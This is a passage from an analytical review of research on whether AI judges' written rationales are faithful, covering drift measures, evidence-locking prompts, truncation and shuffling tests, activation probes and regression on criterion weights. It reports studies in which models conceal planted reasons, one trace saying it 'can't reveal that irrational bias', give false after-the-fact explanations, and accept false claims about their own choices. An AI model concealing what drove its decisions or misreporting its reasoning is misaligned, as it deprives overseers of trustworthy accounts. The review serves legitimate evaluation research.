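To measure rationale anchoring, *Faithful or Fabricated?* keeps only the comparisons where the verdict under Flip matches the verdict under Blind. It converts both explanations into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and computes

drift = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2,

where x and y are the two embeddings and cos measures how closely they point the same way. Identical explanations score 0 and exactly opposite ones score 1. The researchers average this over all the retained comparisons. They report drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge, which they read as substantial rewriting.

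Those figures are hard to believe. By the formula, a drift of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, and 0.81 requires about −0.6. Two short English explanations of the same choice between the same summaries would normally have a clearly positive cosine, however much the wording changed. The paper's later tests, which pad a summary or make its tone more confident, give drifts of 0.08 to 0.28, which are far more plausible. The high figures may come from a calculation other than the one the paper describes.

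Even a correct drift figure would need something to be compared with. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's wording, and a judge shown labels may use them as names ("the LLM summary is clearer"). Either would change the embedding even if the reasons stayed the same. A better baseline would be the drift caused by a trivial edit to the prompt.

A second measure is the share of explanations whose embedding is closer to a description of the label that the condition favours than to a description of the other label. Mistral-7B scored about 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B 0.25 to 0.35, and the rest 0.10 or less. All of these are below 0.5, so most explanations were closer to the other label. The scores could still indicate anchoring if the same explanations scored much lower without labels, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

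The padding and confidence tests are more informative for training, because the policy being trained controls both features. With the basic prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations echoed the padding cue, for example by treating extra length as detail, and 48% to 67% echoed the confidence cue. These percentages also depend on an automatic scorer, and the researchers describe them as relative diagnostics that still need human validation.

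The design is good, but this study gives much stronger evidence that labels affect verdicts than that judges rewrite their reasons to match. A more convincing version would have people list the specific faults and merits each explanation mentions, without seeing the labels, and count how many appear or disappear when only the labels change.

### A definition that an honest judge would fail

The paper starts from a formal definition of faithfulness. If X is the evidence in the texts, r the verdict and e the explanation, then a faithful explanation must satisfy

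Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X).

Once someone knows the evidence, reading the explanation must not change the probability they give to each verdict. This requirement is meant to rule out explanations that carry traces of some hidden influence.

But a sincere judge can break this condition. Suppose a judge samples its answers and, on a close pair, picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, each time accurately reporting what decided its choice. An observer who knows the texts gives A a probability of 0.6 before reading the explanation, and close to 1 after reading "A is more accurate, and that outweighs B's better style". To satisfy the condition, the explanation would have to give no clue to the verdict.

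The condition is also too easy to meet. The experiments ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model give the same output every time. With the labels fixed, the texts then determine the verdict, so no explanation can add information about it, and even a false explanation meets the condition.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't test this definition directly, so they test cue invariance instead. A judge is cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant cue, with the texts held fixed, changes neither its verdicts nor the measurable properties of its explanations. Cue invariance is desirable in a judge, but it isn't the same as faithfulness. A judge that wrote "I marked this down because the label says software produced it" would fail the test even though it had named what lowered the score. A judge could also pass a label test with unfaithful explanations, for example if it ignored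 every label and rewarded length without saying so, while always praising accuracy.

Holding the verdict fixed doesn't fully solve this. A judge might choose the first summary for its accuracy under Blind and for its label under Flip, and report the true reason each time. Changed reasons are evidence that the judge made them up only when they attribute new merits or faults to a text that hasn't changed.

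### Locking the evidence first

The proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge first write notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. The procedure then locks the notes. Using only those notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The total scores determine the ranking, and a one-sentence justification must refer to the notes.

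Verdicts became much steadier. Under Flip, Gemma-2-9B chose candidate 1 in 39 comparisons and candidate 2 in 38, with ties in the other 923. Under Blind, the counts were 34, 29 and 937. Across the five judges, revisions after the reveal fell to between 5% and 22%, and the share of explanations that echoed padding fell to between 15% and 26%.

A prompt that named the criteria without locking any notes did not have this effect. It produced many ties without labels, but Mistral-7B's choices of candidate 1 rose from 206 to 920 under Truth. As printed, the prompt still puts the verdict before the explanation, so it may not have made the judge work through the criteria first.

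Most of the stability under Proof-Before-Preference comes from ties, which made up 82% to 94% of verdicts. The human check suggests that a tie is usually right for near-identical summaries. But these results don't show how the method performs when one answer is better, which is the case that matters most in training. A policy also learns little from a judge that declares most comparisons ties.

Locking the evidence stops a judge from rewriting it to fit a verdict, but doesn't keep bias out of it, because the judge can see the labels while it writes its notes. A judge influenced by the "LLM" label could quote a smooth sentence from one summary and a clumsy one from the other, and describe both accurately. Its choice of passages would be biased, even though the scores followed from the notes, the ranking followed from the scores, and the final justification cited real passages.

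Hiding the labels during note-taking would address that case but can't address tone or padding, which are part of the answer. The printed prompt also leaves the summaries and labels visible during scoring, so only an instruction restricts the judge to its notes.

### Asking a model to explain itself afterwards

An auditor who doubts a rationale might ask the judge what drove its decision. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* gives some reason to distrust the reply, though it studied models making lists, not judges grading answers. The study's strength is that the researchers knew one cause of each changed answer because they had planted it.

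The researchers used 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", each with an item that models almost always include, such as Einstein for the scientists. At the start of the model's reasoning trace, they inserted a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, while others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. They then asked the model why the item was missing.

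| Model | Lists with the item: no plant | Plausible plant | Extreme plant | Disclosed plausible plant | Disclosed extreme plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When asked about the missing item, the models usually gave other explanations. One was that Einstein had done most of his work before the 20th century, although he published special relativity in 1905. Here the model gives a false reason in place of the one in its trace, which goes further than leaving the reason out.

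Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. The method section says the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but the results cover all 30,000 lists with a planted reason, including those that kept the item and so had no omission to explain. If the researchers counted those lists as non-disclosure, excluding them would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons from 35% to about 63%. Its rate for extreme reasons would rise only to about 7%, so the gap between the two would remain.

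That gap suggests that models are much more likely to repeat a respectable reason than a shameful one. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's trace mentions the planted hatred and includes the line "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." The system prompt had told the model that its reasoning was private, which may have encouraged concealment. If AI judges behave similarly, they would be least likely to disclose the influences an auditor most needs to know about, but this study doesn't test that.

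*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a related test in which fifteen models acting as judges chose between two responses and gave reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked each model for choosing the response it had rejected and asked what made that response better. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases.

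When a model accepts a false claim about which response it preferred, the reasons it then gives can't be the reasons for its original choice. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called a response "unhelpful and repetitive", but when told it had preferred that response, it praised the same text as focused and clear. It caught the other 99 of the pilot's 100 false claims.

People also do this, and more often than AI judges do. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot responses and secretly swapped some of their choices before asking them to explain. The participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected.

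The models did better partly because they could see their earlier reasons. When the first turn contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly for four of the fifteen models, while six still caught nearly every false claim. Asking a judge to explain a verdict it originally gave without reasons is therefore a poor check for at least some models, because they will explain a verdict they never gave.

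## Does the written reasoning produce the score?

Many judges write their reasons before their verdict, so the reasons could affect the verdict. But if a judge would have given the same verdict whatever it wrote, an auditor searching its critiques for an exploit would be reading text that had no effect on the reward.

### How reasons can come first and change nothing

Suppose a user asks why leaves turn red in autumn. A judge compares a short answer, A, with a long one, B. The judge writes that B "explains the pigments more clearly" and then picks B.

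When the judge gives its verdict, its input still contains the question and both answers, along with the rationale. It can base its choice on the answers alone. Or B's length may have biased it towards B before it wrote anything, and that bias then produced both the praise and the verdict. In both cases, the praise comes first and agrees with the verdict, but deleting the praise would not change the verdict.

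Researchers test whether the written reasoning produces the answer by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The table lists what each type of alteration would show about a judge.

| Intervention | If the verdict changes | If it stays the same | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reasoning | Writing something mattered | The judge can reach this verdict without the text | The new instructions may change the verdict themselves |
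| Cut it short and force a verdict | Something in the missing part mattered | The judge had settled by that point | The missing part may only have announced the choice |
| Scramble the steps | Their order mattered | Their order didn't matter, though their content might | Some reasons have no natural order |
| Replace it with a rationale for the other side | The verdict can follow the text | Something else outweighs the text | A judge may defer to text it would never have written |

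In the leaf example, the replacement test would swap the praise for B with a rationale that favours A. Such rationales are easy to generate, as Ye and colleagues did for Con-J by having a model argue for either answer. If the judge then picks A, its verdict can follow its text, which procedures like Proof-Before-Preference rely on. That still doesn't show where its usual rationales come from, because the judge might follow any rationale it is given but normally write one to suit a preference it already has.

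A verdict that stays the same after an intervention is also ambiguous. The judge may be able to reach the same choice in two ways, through its reasons or directly from the answers. Removing the reasons would then leave the verdict unchanged, even if they would have been enough to produce it.

### A number for how much the reasoning matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the truncation test into a single score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They stop a model's reasoning after k tokens, force it to answer, and record p_k, the probability it gives to the answer it reached with the full text. If the full text has T tokens, then

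CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the final answer and anything else, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With these base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

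Suppose three judges each write a four-sentence rationale and end up assigning B a 95% probability. For simplicity, this example measures that probability after each sentence instead of after each token.

| Judge | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a case | 50% | 60% | 90% | 95% | 0.09 |
| Has already settled | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.00 |
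| Announces a choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% | 0.15 |

For the first judge's opening sentence, H(0.725) is 0.849, and the average of H(0.5) and H(0.95) is 0.643, so the divergence is about 0.205. The divergences for the later sentences are 0.141, 0.007 and 0, and the average across all four sentences is about 0.09.

The second judge's answer was fixed as B by the end of its first sentence, so its CIR is practically zero. The third judge has the highest CIR, although its first three sentences had no effect. Its answer remained undecided until it wrote "Overall, B is better." A high CIR shows that the answer depended on something in the text, but that could be just the sentence that announces the answer.

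The scores also depend on the number of possible answers. A judge that starts at 50% cannot score above about 0.31. On a puzzle with twenty possible answers, a model might start at 5%, and the divergence between 5% and 95% is 0.71. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues favoured tasks with more than two possible answers, so a score that counts as low in their study might be respectable for a judge choosing between two responses.

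They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym, a collection that a program can mark. The reward depended on the final answer, not the reasoning. CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. On one task, rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model could become more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

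Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that where CIR is near zero, the model had effectively decided before it began to write. CIR alone can't establish this, because a model that gives its final answer a 20% chance from beginning to end also has a CIR of zero, though it hasn't decided anything. A second experiment, in which they trained the same model to answer without reasoning, makes their conclusion more plausible. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low both on CIR and on a test of whether another model could recover the answer from it, the model trained to answer directly did about as well, averaging five percentage points better. On the other tasks, the model trained with reasoning did 18 points better.

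The usual training for judges also ignores their written reasons, so those reasons could stop affecting the scores too. But this isn't inevitable. On eight tasks where CIR had been close to zero, the researchers showed the model 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before the same reward training. CIR then reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations.

### What truncation takes away

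Cutting a text short interrupts the reasoning, but it also removes information. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, argue that truncation scores mix these two effects. To show this, they took a reasoning trace and inserted one sentence that gave away the answer, changing its position but leaving the other steps alone. They think a good measure should give about the same score wherever the sentence goes. The score from Early Answering, the truncation test that Lanham and colleagues used, ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the sentence's position.

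Their alternative keeps every step and shuffles the order. They split the trace at line breaks, make two shuffled versions, and calculate

F = ℓ(original) − average ℓ(shuffled),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the model gives to the original answer. A large F means that shuffling made the answer much less likely. In the insertion test, F only ranged from 0.07 to 0.12.

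The different scales of the measures make this comparison less decisive. The highest scrambling score is 1.7 times the lowest, which is better than the ratio of 2.7 for Early Answering but slightly worse than the 1.5 for a test that adds mistakes to the reasoning. It is also debatable whether the score should stay the same, because the later steps have less to contribute once a trace has revealed the answer.

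The stronger evidence comes from using these measures as training rewards. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on logic puzzles and number games, rewarding correct answers. In most versions, they also rewarded a high score on one of the measures. They then tested whether the models admitted to using hints that had changed their answers, and how well the models solved new kinds of puzzle.

| Extra reward | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Informative steps | Hints acknowledged | Accuracy on new kinds of puzzle |
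|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 52% | 18.8% | 41.8% |
| Early Answering | 350 | 41% | 4.8% | 34.2% |
| CIR | 316 | 31% | 10.7% | 34.2% |
| Scrambling | 1,762 | 54% | 34.0% | 46.8% |

Rewarding high truncation scores made the reasoning shorter and less useful. Only 30% of the traces from the CIR-trained model explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for the scrambling-trained model. The researchers suggest that a model can raise its truncation score by writing so little useful reasoning that its final answer is close to a guess, which changes easily wherever the reasoning is cut.

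By contrast, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had earlier found that when they added CIR to the reward, accuracy held up and the reasoning contained more steps specific to the task. The two studies used different models and puzzles, and their results may conflict less than they seem to. In the later study, the CIR reward lowered accuracy by only two points on new examples of the puzzles used in training, and most of the damage appeared on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

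Rewarding the scrambling score also raised the model's sycophancy score to 0.218, from 0.139 with the correct-answer reward alone, and made the model less likely to refuse questions it should have refused. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model which depends more on its own text is also more likely to carry errors from that text into its answer. Making a judge rely on its rationale could therefore make it easier to mislead, as well as easier to audit.

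Scrambling is also a better test of derivations than of critiques. A judge might write that B is accurate, that A is shorter, and that B gives a useful example. These sentences mean the same in any order, so shuffling them could leave the verdict unchanged even if all three influenced it. The procedure skips traces with fewer than four steps, which would exclude many short rationales.

### Judges with and without explanations

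The truncation and scrambling experiments used puzzles with checkable answers, so they don't directly test judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 judges with and without written explanations. Their standard prompt asks for an explanation followed by a verdict, while the comparison prompt asks for only the verdict.

For each of 650 questions, the judges compared every pair of six answers, in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Feng and colleagues point out that the hard set resembles reinforcement learning, where a judge has to tell apart similar outputs from one model.

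The table shows the percentage of pairs on which some of the judges gave inconsistent verdicts when the answers changed places.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
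| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

On the easy set, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without explanations. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues describe this as a difference in capability, with weaker judges needing explanations and some of the best performing well without them. The pattern doesn't fully fit that description, because GPT-4o-mini became more consistent without explanations, while the more capable GPT-5-Chat became slightly less consistent.

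The study doesn't report how many verdicts changed, but the larger differences imply a minimum. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency on the hard set rose by almost 24 points, so, apart from random variation, at least one of its two verdicts must have changed on at least about 24% of the pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, the minimum is about 12%. Asking for explanations clearly affected these judges' verdicts, though it made DeepSeek-V3's less consistent.

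Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate barely changed, but its written reasoning may still have affected its verdicts, because many of them could have changed in ways that offset each other. Gemini is also a reasoning model, so it may have worked through the comparison in a separate trace even when told to output only a verdict.

The larger changes don't show that the stated reasons mattered either. The two prompts give different instructions, and each extra token gives a model more computation before it chooses, regardless of the token's content. A control with meaningless filler of the same length would help separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of extra computation. Without one, these results show that explaining can change a verdict, but they don't show whether a judge that praises an answer's accuracy chose it because it was accurate.

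### Looking inside the judge

Another approach is to look at a judge's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. If the activations already contained the verdict before the judge wrote the first word of its rationale, that would suggest the judge had decided early. Two recent studies examine judges' activations, but neither establishes whether the decision came before the reasons.

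Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tried to predict whether a judge would change its choice when two answers swapped places. They tested three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 534 pairs. Each judge wrote brief reasons, then a confidence score, then its verdict. Swapping the answers changed the choice on 31% to 50% of the pairs, so writing reasons first didn't prevent position bias in these small judges.

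The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, on a single run of each comparison. It predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85, depending on the judge. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the gap between its scores for the two verdicts, and the difference in the answers' lengths. The probe also worked on a second benchmark without retraining.

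A judge's activations can therefore contain signs of an unreliable verdict that its stated confidence doesn't fully reflect. But Shaik and colleagues recorded the activations after the judge had written its reasons, immediately before the verdict, so the signal could have been there from the start or built up as the judge wrote. They also warn that information can be decoded from activations even if the model didn't use it.

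In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar-adversarial, a set of answer pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on the judges' activations and human labels agreed with them 84.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

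They also tested 41 judges with patching, which means copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the verdict changed. The median judge's verdict first flipped when they patched a layer 58% of the way through the network. They could read the verdict directly from the activations only at about 91% of the way through.

These percentages don't prove that the judge decides before it explains. They refer to layers of the network, and text passes through all the layers every time the model predicts a token. A decision that forms 58% of the way through the layers could still come after a long rationale. According to the paper's description of its set-up, the verdict comes from the model's probabilities for the possible choices. The description doesn't mention written reasons.

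The interventions do show that some biases have identifiable causes inside the network. Switching off a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. This is direct evidence of a mechanism behind the verdicts, and it doesn't rely on the judge's written reasons.

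The 84.6% figure is harder to interpret. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that information can be decoded from a judge's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two but say they haven't shown the third, so the figure doesn't establish that the judges reached the right answer internally and then gave the wrong one. The earliest point at which patching could change a judge's verdict was also almost unrelated to how much the judge's probe improved on that verdict (a correlation of 0.06).

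Researchers could test this more directly by recording the judge's activations before it writes its first word and measuring how well they predict the eventual verdict. Accurate predictions alone wouldn't show whether the written reasoning produces the verdict, because an obviously better answer makes the verdict predictable however the judge reaches it. Researchers would also have to change the early activations while holding the rationale fixed, to see whether the change affects the verdict other than through the text.

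### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Even when reasoning affects the answer, some sentences may matter much more than others. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text shows which ones do. They used solutions to mathematics problems, mostly from small Qwen3 models. They had the model continue from each step 50 times and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They defined a step's importance as the change it made to that rate.

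In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look like routine self-checking. The first said that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which didn't change the rate. The later one said that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps. Capable models did better than a baseline set by how common such steps are, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the estimates. Training a model for the task helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer but much less with correct ones, which suggests that the text only partly reveals which steps matter.

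Du and colleagues' measure differs from truncation because it lets the model keep reasoning instead of forcing an answer. A high chance of success at the first step can therefore still depend on the reasoning that follows. Turning on a small model's thinking mode, which makes it write a long reasoning trace, raised from 24% to 61% the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step. Du and colleagues take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But someone who can reliably do long division on paper is also likely to succeed from the first step, and still needs to write out the working. A low score on their measure may mean that a step was predictable, or that the model would have found another way to the answer. Neither would show that the reasoning plays no part in producing the answer.

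The experiment is relevant to plans to have a second model monitor critiques during training, although it used mathematical reasoning and so doesn't measure how well anyone can read a judge's critique. If a critique praises an answer's accuracy, structure and tone, the monitor has to work out which of them affected the score. In the experiment, capable models often couldn't tell from the text which mathematical steps had mattered.

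## Do the criteria a judge cites account for its overall score?

A reader often can't tell from a single critique which remark decided the verdict. But if a judge grades many answers on accuracy and style as well as overall, researchers can estimate how much each criterion counted toward the overall score. These estimates, the judge's revealed weights, come from its verdicts, so they can differ from the priorities stated in its critiques.

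### Estimating the weights

Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers, A and B. On each criterion it gives +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better. Its overall verdict runs from −3 (B is far better) to +3 (A is far better). Here are four invented comparisons:

| Pair | Accuracy | Style | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

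A linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce the overall verdicts:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × style + error.

"Best" means the smallest sum of squared errors. Here, b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 1.5 reproduce every verdict exactly. For pair 2, they give 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Style therefore counts three times as much as accuracy, even if the judge calls accuracy the main consideration in every critique. The judge could truthfully write of pair 2 that A is more accurate and B is better written, and a reader would have no reason to suspect a problem.

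The regression also shows how much of the variation in the verdicts the criteria account for. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the verdicts from their average).

In the example, R² is 1. Now suppose the judge also favors longer answers. It sees each combination of grades twice, adding a point to its verdict when A is longer and subtracting a point when B is longer. The squared distances now add up to 28. The regression gives the same weights as before but leaves squared errors of 8, so R² is 1 − 8/28, or about 0.71. The remaining 29% of the variation comes from length, which the judge never graded.

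### Verdicts that the criteria barely explain

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Judges compared each model's response with one from a fixed baseline model. In a single reply, they graded correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style on a five-point scale, briefly justified each grade, and then gave an overall verdict, also on a five-point scale. The prompt prohibited any other criteria.

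Feuer and colleagues call the share of variance explained "schematic adherence". They calculate it twice, once with a linear regression and once with a regression that also includes squared grades and products of two grades, and use the higher figure.

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
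| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

In the lowest case, the five criteria explain only about a tenth of the variation in the overall verdicts. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric they are given. They also report that the judges largely ignored conciseness in their overall verdicts, although the rubric listed it.

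A low R² may also reflect an inconsistent judge rather than a hidden criterion. In the invented example, R² would still have been about 0.71 if the judge had added or subtracted the point by coin toss instead of by length. Such noise is common. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6% when judges repeat the same judgment at temperature 1, a setting that lets a model's output vary. Repeating the judgments can separate the two explanations, because the effect of a coin toss would average out and a preference for length would remain. In a later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) ran judges five times to measure this variation separately from schematic adherence.

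A narrow range of scores also lowers R². If all the answers are about equally good, the criteria have little variation to explain, and any noise or hidden preference accounts for a larger share of the variance. In the length example, R² falls from 0.71 to 0.50 when the sample is limited to pairs where accuracy and style conflict, although the judge hasn't changed. The effect can be large. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared only ten current frontier models, differences between the models accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of its four question sets. A similar problem arises in training because a policy's outputs are often alike.

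A narrow range of answers is a less obvious explanation for the Arena-Hard results, because one set of the models judged ran from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. But a judge could still have given a narrow range of grades, since its prompt included an instruction to declare a tie when in doubt.

The prompt may also have lowered schematic adherence by telling judges to decide how much each criterion should count for each task. A judge might decide factual questions entirely on accuracy and poems entirely on style, so that its criterion grades fully determine its verdicts. Yet if both tasks were equally common, and so were all four combinations of grades, a single regression would give the two criteria equal weight and explain only half the variance. Feuer and colleagues define a way to fit separate weights to different groups of questions, but their main figures come from a single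 set of weights.

DeepSeek-R1-32B's low score may also come partly from the software recording "no preference" when it couldn't extract a grade from the model's output. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's criterion grades without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. It could weaken the link between the criteria and the verdict, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.10 and 0.74.

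### Why a high figure can mislead too

The judges gave their criterion grades and overall verdict in the same reply. A judge that favoured A for its length could mark A as better on every criterion and then declare it the winner. The regression would then predict the verdicts perfectly, even though it left out the length preference that drove them.

Scores on the criteria in this experiment tended to rise and fall together, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. This could be because the judge formed a general impression and graded everything to match, or because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Either way, the weights are hard to separate. If the judge in the first table had seen only pairs 1 and 4, where accuracy and style agree, any two weights adding up to 2 would have reproduced its verdicts.

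Averaging can also hide the problem. After the benchmark's standard procedure turned the individual verdicts into a ranking of models, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ranking hides uncertainty in those verdicts. A policy in training receives a reward for each output, so an auditor would learn more from a regression on individual verdicts.

### Judges that agree on the details and disagree on the winner

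In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked about each criterion in a separate call to reduce the risk of one grade influencing another. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail or factual accuracy. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 182.7 million attribute judgments.

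Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. These figures exclude two judges whose attribute grades depended heavily on the order of the responses. With all 21 judges included, agreement when the winners differed was 83.6%.

In one case, 19 judges compared two pieces of advice, A and B, about exercising at home. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave the same answer in both presentation orders found A more insightful. Yet the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better overall.

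The agreement rates probably overstate how similarly the judges assess responses, because Cao and colleagues counted an attribute comparison only if both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses were swapped. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in 64.2% of comparisons and on the correctness of the final answer in 66%. Many disagreements are therefore about what the responses got right, which different priorities can't explain.

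To estimate those priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each judge:

Pr(judge picks A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight on that attribute, and b is any general leaning towards A or B. As in the formula for scalar reward models, σ turns the total into a probability. The fitted model predicted about 82% of the judges' choices correctly.

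Each judge's attribute weights were stable. Estimates from separate halves of a judge's data had a reliability of 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 would be perfect. The weights differed more between judges, with an average correlation of only 0.609. The correlation was 0.575 when the researchers fitted every judge's weights to the same attribute grades, so the differences didn't arise just because the judges had graded the attributes differently. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

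Pairs of judges chose different winners in 14.5% of cases where they agreed on every attribute both had graded consistently, with at least 20 such attributes per case. A critique can therefore describe both responses accurately but omit the weighting that decided between them. The study measured attribute grades given on request, not the contents of written critiques, so it doesn't show how often critiques state their weighting.

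Cao and colleagues caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. The difference matters because many of the 87 attributes overlap. If clearer responses in the data also tend to be shorter, a large weight on clarity could reflect a preference for brevity. The weight would still predict the judge's choices on similar data, but making a response clearer without shortening it might not change the judge's choice.

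Giving the judge a list of criteria doesn't determine how much weight it puts on each one either. Cao and colleagues took the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference labels and gave them to four judges as a rubric. With the rubric, Qwen3.5-4B agreed with the labels more often, but the weights inferred from its verdicts moved further from those that best fitted the labels. For all four judges, the original attribute grades predicted verdicts made with the rubric less well than verdicts made without it.

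### When the rubric doesn't settle the winner

Some rubrics list criteria but give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. Response A describes walking and taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option. Each passes two of the four criteria, and the rubric allows either of the weightings below.

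| Criterion | A | B | Weighting that favours detail | Weighting that favours brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Total for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

Response A wins by 0.40 under one weighting and loses by 0.40 under the other. Pan and colleagues propose that a rubric supports a winner only if that response wins under every weighting the rubric allows, so here the rubric supports neither response. A judge that names a winner anyway has to add a premise about which criteria matter more. Pan and colleagues call an unsupported verdict that leaves this premise unstated "silent value completion". They make no claim about the judge's reasoning or intentions.

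They tested this with a benchmark that separates the final decision from the grading. Six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off or unavailable, received finished grades on five criteria. The instructions told them to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to label conflicts "underdetermined". They were explicitly told not to weight the criteria or go with the majority.

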